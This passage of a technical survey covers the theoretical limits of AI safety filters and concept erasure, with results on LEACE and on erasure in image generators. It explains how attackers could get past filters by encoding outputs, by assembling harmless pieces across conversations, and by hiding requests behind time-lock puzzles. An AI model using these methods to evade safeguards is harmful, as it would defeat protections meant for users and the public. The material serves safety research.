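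Both papers acknowledge that real outputs have a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as a huge table with the correct answer for each output. The theorem also has little relevance to filtering nudity or cartoon characters, since recognising them does not require predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

Amer and colleagues show that controlling actions can be easier than judging text in advance. A monitor that observes every action of a running program and can stop any of them can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. A check on a finished picture has a similar advantage over a prompt filter.

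### Reversible codes and permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues offer a second proof that does cover outputs of limited length. They assume the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user asks for, and that the filter checks only the answer. They also assume a coded text is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it. They conclude that the filter must then permit everything or nothing.

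To prove this, suppose the filter permits one text and forbids another. Some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, and the user might know that code. The permitted text could therefore be an encoding of the forbidden one, so the filter has to forbid it too, which contradicts the assumption that the filter permits it.

No company needs to meet this standard. Any weather report could stand for any forbidden text under some code, but hardly any readers of weather reports have such a code. The user also has to tell the model which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that check the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

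The paper's third argument applies even to a filter that classifies every answer correctly. A user could ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a similar idea, in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent step and together poison someone. Even a filter that permits only two answers lets through one bit of information per conversation, so enough conversations could in principle convey anything.

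However, the user must know how to combine the parts, and that knowledge may be most of what the filter was meant to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring could help because it can link requests that look harmless individually.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

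A company normally wants its filter to cost much less to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to let an attacker defeat a prompt filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once.

Solving one such puzzle means squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Take $n = 33$ and start from 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$ can skip most of these steps. They calculate $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, find that the remainder of $2^{10}$ after division by 20 is 4, and get the answer from $2^4 = 16$. When $n$ is large enough, nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time, so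 everyone except the puzzle's maker has to do all the squarings.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is an attacker and a language model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the harmless ones. The attacker hides a harmful request behind a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. The filter has to treat both kinds of prompt alike, so it either lets the harmful requests through or blocks the harmless ones.

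If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to filters with far more computing power. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3. These also fail if a hidden signal can survive the rewriting, although nobody has yet built a signal that is fully proven to do so.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that Claude or DALL-E is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior may be contrived, since they designed it to look for locked messages and follow them. They reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million.

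Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model. But in that proof the harm is also locked behind a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long to solve. An ordinary user presumably could not solve it either, so the result fits unforeseeable consequences better than content a user wants to see. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A recognisable picture of the Eiffel Tower is such a case.

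They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. This is the strongest theoretical argument for placing safeguards inside the model, where a probe could in principle detect the harmful request once the model had unlocked it. They do not prove that any internal safeguard works.

### Removing what a linear predictor can use

Erasure has a narrow guarantee of its own. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that edits embeddings so that no linear predictor can recover a chosen concept. Linear predictors, which include the simplest probes, score an embedding with a weighted sum.

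Let $X$ be the embedding, and let $C$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The concept is safe from linear predictors exactly when every coordinate $X_i$ has zero covariance with $C$, meaning that the two do not tend to rise or fall together. If $p$ is the share of cases with the concept, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, C) = p(1-p)\,(m_{1,i} - m_{0,i}),$$

where $m_{1,i}$ and $m_{0,i}$ are the averages of that coordinate with and without the concept. The covariance is therefore zero when the two averages are equal.

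Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score for a group is the score it gives to the group's average embedding. Two groups with the same average embedding therefore get the same average score, and Belrose and colleagues prove that the predictor can then do no better than a constant guess. Their proof covers convex measures of error, which include those normally used in training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still carry some information about the ranking of individual cases.

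Many edits would make the averages equal, including one that replaces every embedding with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest change, on average, that does so:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Suppose the embeddings with the tower are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and those without it are (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. Only the first coordinate covaries with the tower. LEACE sets it to its average of 1 and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so both groups become (1, 1) and (1, −1).

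In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers at predicting a person's gender to chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves alone

Now suppose that the concept depends on how two coordinates combine:

| Class | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
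| A | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the four points are equally common, both classes have a mean of (0, 0), and neither coordinate covaries with the class. LEACE therefore leaves every point unchanged, but multiplying the coordinates still identifies the class every time.

Image generators and language models constantly combine numbers in this way because most of their layers are nonlinear. A linear guarantee about one layer could therefore prevent a simple probe from detecting a concept while the rest of the model still uses it. The guarantee also concerns averages over a chosen collection of embeddings, and a newly invented code may produce embeddings unlike any in that collection.

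Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor while keeping the embedding useful, unless the developers know in detail how the data were generated. They note that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to remove nonlinear traces gradually and measured how much this damaged the embeddings. They found less damage in more capable models, which separate concepts better.

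### The least that perfect erasure must remove

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information can survive if no predictor of any kind can recover the concept. It assumes a finite number of possible embeddings, each belonging to only one class. The eraser receives the embedding but not a separate label for the concept.

The result uses entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely points have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $X'$ be the erased embedding. A standard identity gives

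$$I(X';X) = I(X';C) + I(X';X \mid C) - I(X';C \mid X).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser worked only from $X$. The middle term cannot exceed the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the class is known, so

$$I(X';X) \le H(X \mid C).$$

In the four-point example, knowing the class leaves two equally likely points, which is 1 bit of information. Erasing the class must therefore remove at least 1 of the original 2 bits. Deleting the second coordinate erases the class and removes only 1 bit, because the first coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. LEACE would not delete it, because the points already meet LEACE's condition. The deletion also destroys anything else the second coordinate represented, such as whether the scene is at night.

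The paper argues that an eraser can reach the bound only if the points in each class have the same set of probabilities. That is true for an eraser that always turns the same input into the same output, but a randomized eraser can reach the bound in other cases too. Suppose class A has two equally likely points, and class B has two points with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The eraser can give three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in both classes. In class A, the first output stands for one point and the other two outputs stand for the second point. In class B, the first two outputs stand for the common point and the third stands for the rare one. The output reveals nothing about the class, but someone who knows the class can recover the point exactly.

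*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that this combination of independence and exact recovery preserves everything unrelated to the concept. Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates and an unknown distribution, so developers can only approximate that combination.

### When concepts are correlated

One bit is a small loss for an embedding that holds thousands, but it may be a bit that other tasks need. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures show the Eiffel Tower, and 45 of those have "Paris" in the caption. Only 5 of the 50 pictures without the tower do. After perfect erasure, any program that reads the embeddings must label the same share of both groups "Paris". If it labels $k$ pictures in each group, it makes at least

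$$|45-k| + |5-k| \ge 40$$

mistakes. It can therefore be right about Paris at most 60% of the time, however good the erasure method is.

Someone with outside information can also work out that a picture shows the tower. If $k$ is 25, the most accurate program labels 25 of the 45 Paris pictures that show the tower and all 5 that don't. Anyone who already knows that a picture is from Paris, and sees that the program did not label it, can infer that it shows the tower.

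Linear erasure leaves more room to keep useful information because it only has to block linear predictors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE so that the embedding keeps its covariance with a chosen task, such as recognising Paris. Nonlinear predictors may still be able to recover the concept.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, apply a similar argument to image generators. They define $\kappa$ as the share of a concept's region of activations that overlaps with other concepts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they estimate it at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. If no prompt produces the erased concept with a probability above $\varepsilon$, they prove that the activations for other concepts must move by an average of at least

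$$\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the pictures can change as the activations move. The idea of the proof is that erasure must push activations out of the concept's region, and prompts for related concepts that share the region move too.

The proof needs a further assumption to get from overlapping regions to an average over prompts, because donkey requests might cover most of the horse region and still be a very small share of all non-horse requests. The bound also measures how much activations move, and a model whose activations have moved might still draw a good donkey.

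The experiments give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on horses, dogs, cats, bears and castles. Their indirect requests left out the concept's name but kept the context, such as a jockey at a racetrack for a horse. The table shows averages for five of the methods, and the last column is relative to the original model.

| Method | Named concept absent | Concept appeared after an indirect request | Related concepts preserved |
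|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 58.7% | 100.0% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method suppressed more than 90% of named requests while preserving more than 80% of related concepts. But STEREO damaged related concepts much more than necessary, since RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion both blocked more indirect requests than it did and preserved about three times as many related concepts. Earlier tests had found that STEREO damaged unrelated concepts too. There may be a limit on how well any method can both block requests and preserve other concepts, but some methods are still far from it.

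### Worst cases and ordinary use

Most of these proofs show that some input gets through, but not how many people will find one or how much effort it will take them. They also don't put an upper limit on failures. The automatic search with readable prompts succeeded almost every time without any cryptography.

Amer and colleagues show that a worst-case result implies little about the average. For any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. It keeps a finite list of the outputs that make up nearly all use, passes the permitted ones on the list and blocks everything else. This filter is impractical, because most long texts are new and the list would be impossibly large, but it shows that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate.

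Measured error rates are usually above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that some harmful outputs remained even when the researchers strengthened their filters and let the filters make more queries. The researchers identified harm by keywords, so the exact level of remaining harm is uncertain.

Amer and colleagues recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate for a particular pattern of use and a particular adversary. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of requests comes from determined users, a fraction $\sigma$ of their attempts succeeds, and each success does at least $\lambda$ of harm. Then the expected harm per request is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, no matter how low the average error rate is in ordinary use.

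Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is an attempt to get past the filter and 1 in 100 attempts succeeds. A service that makes 3 billion pictures a week would produce 30,000 forbidden ones. A filter that let through 1 in 1,000 attempts would also be incomplete, but it would reduce that number to 3,000.
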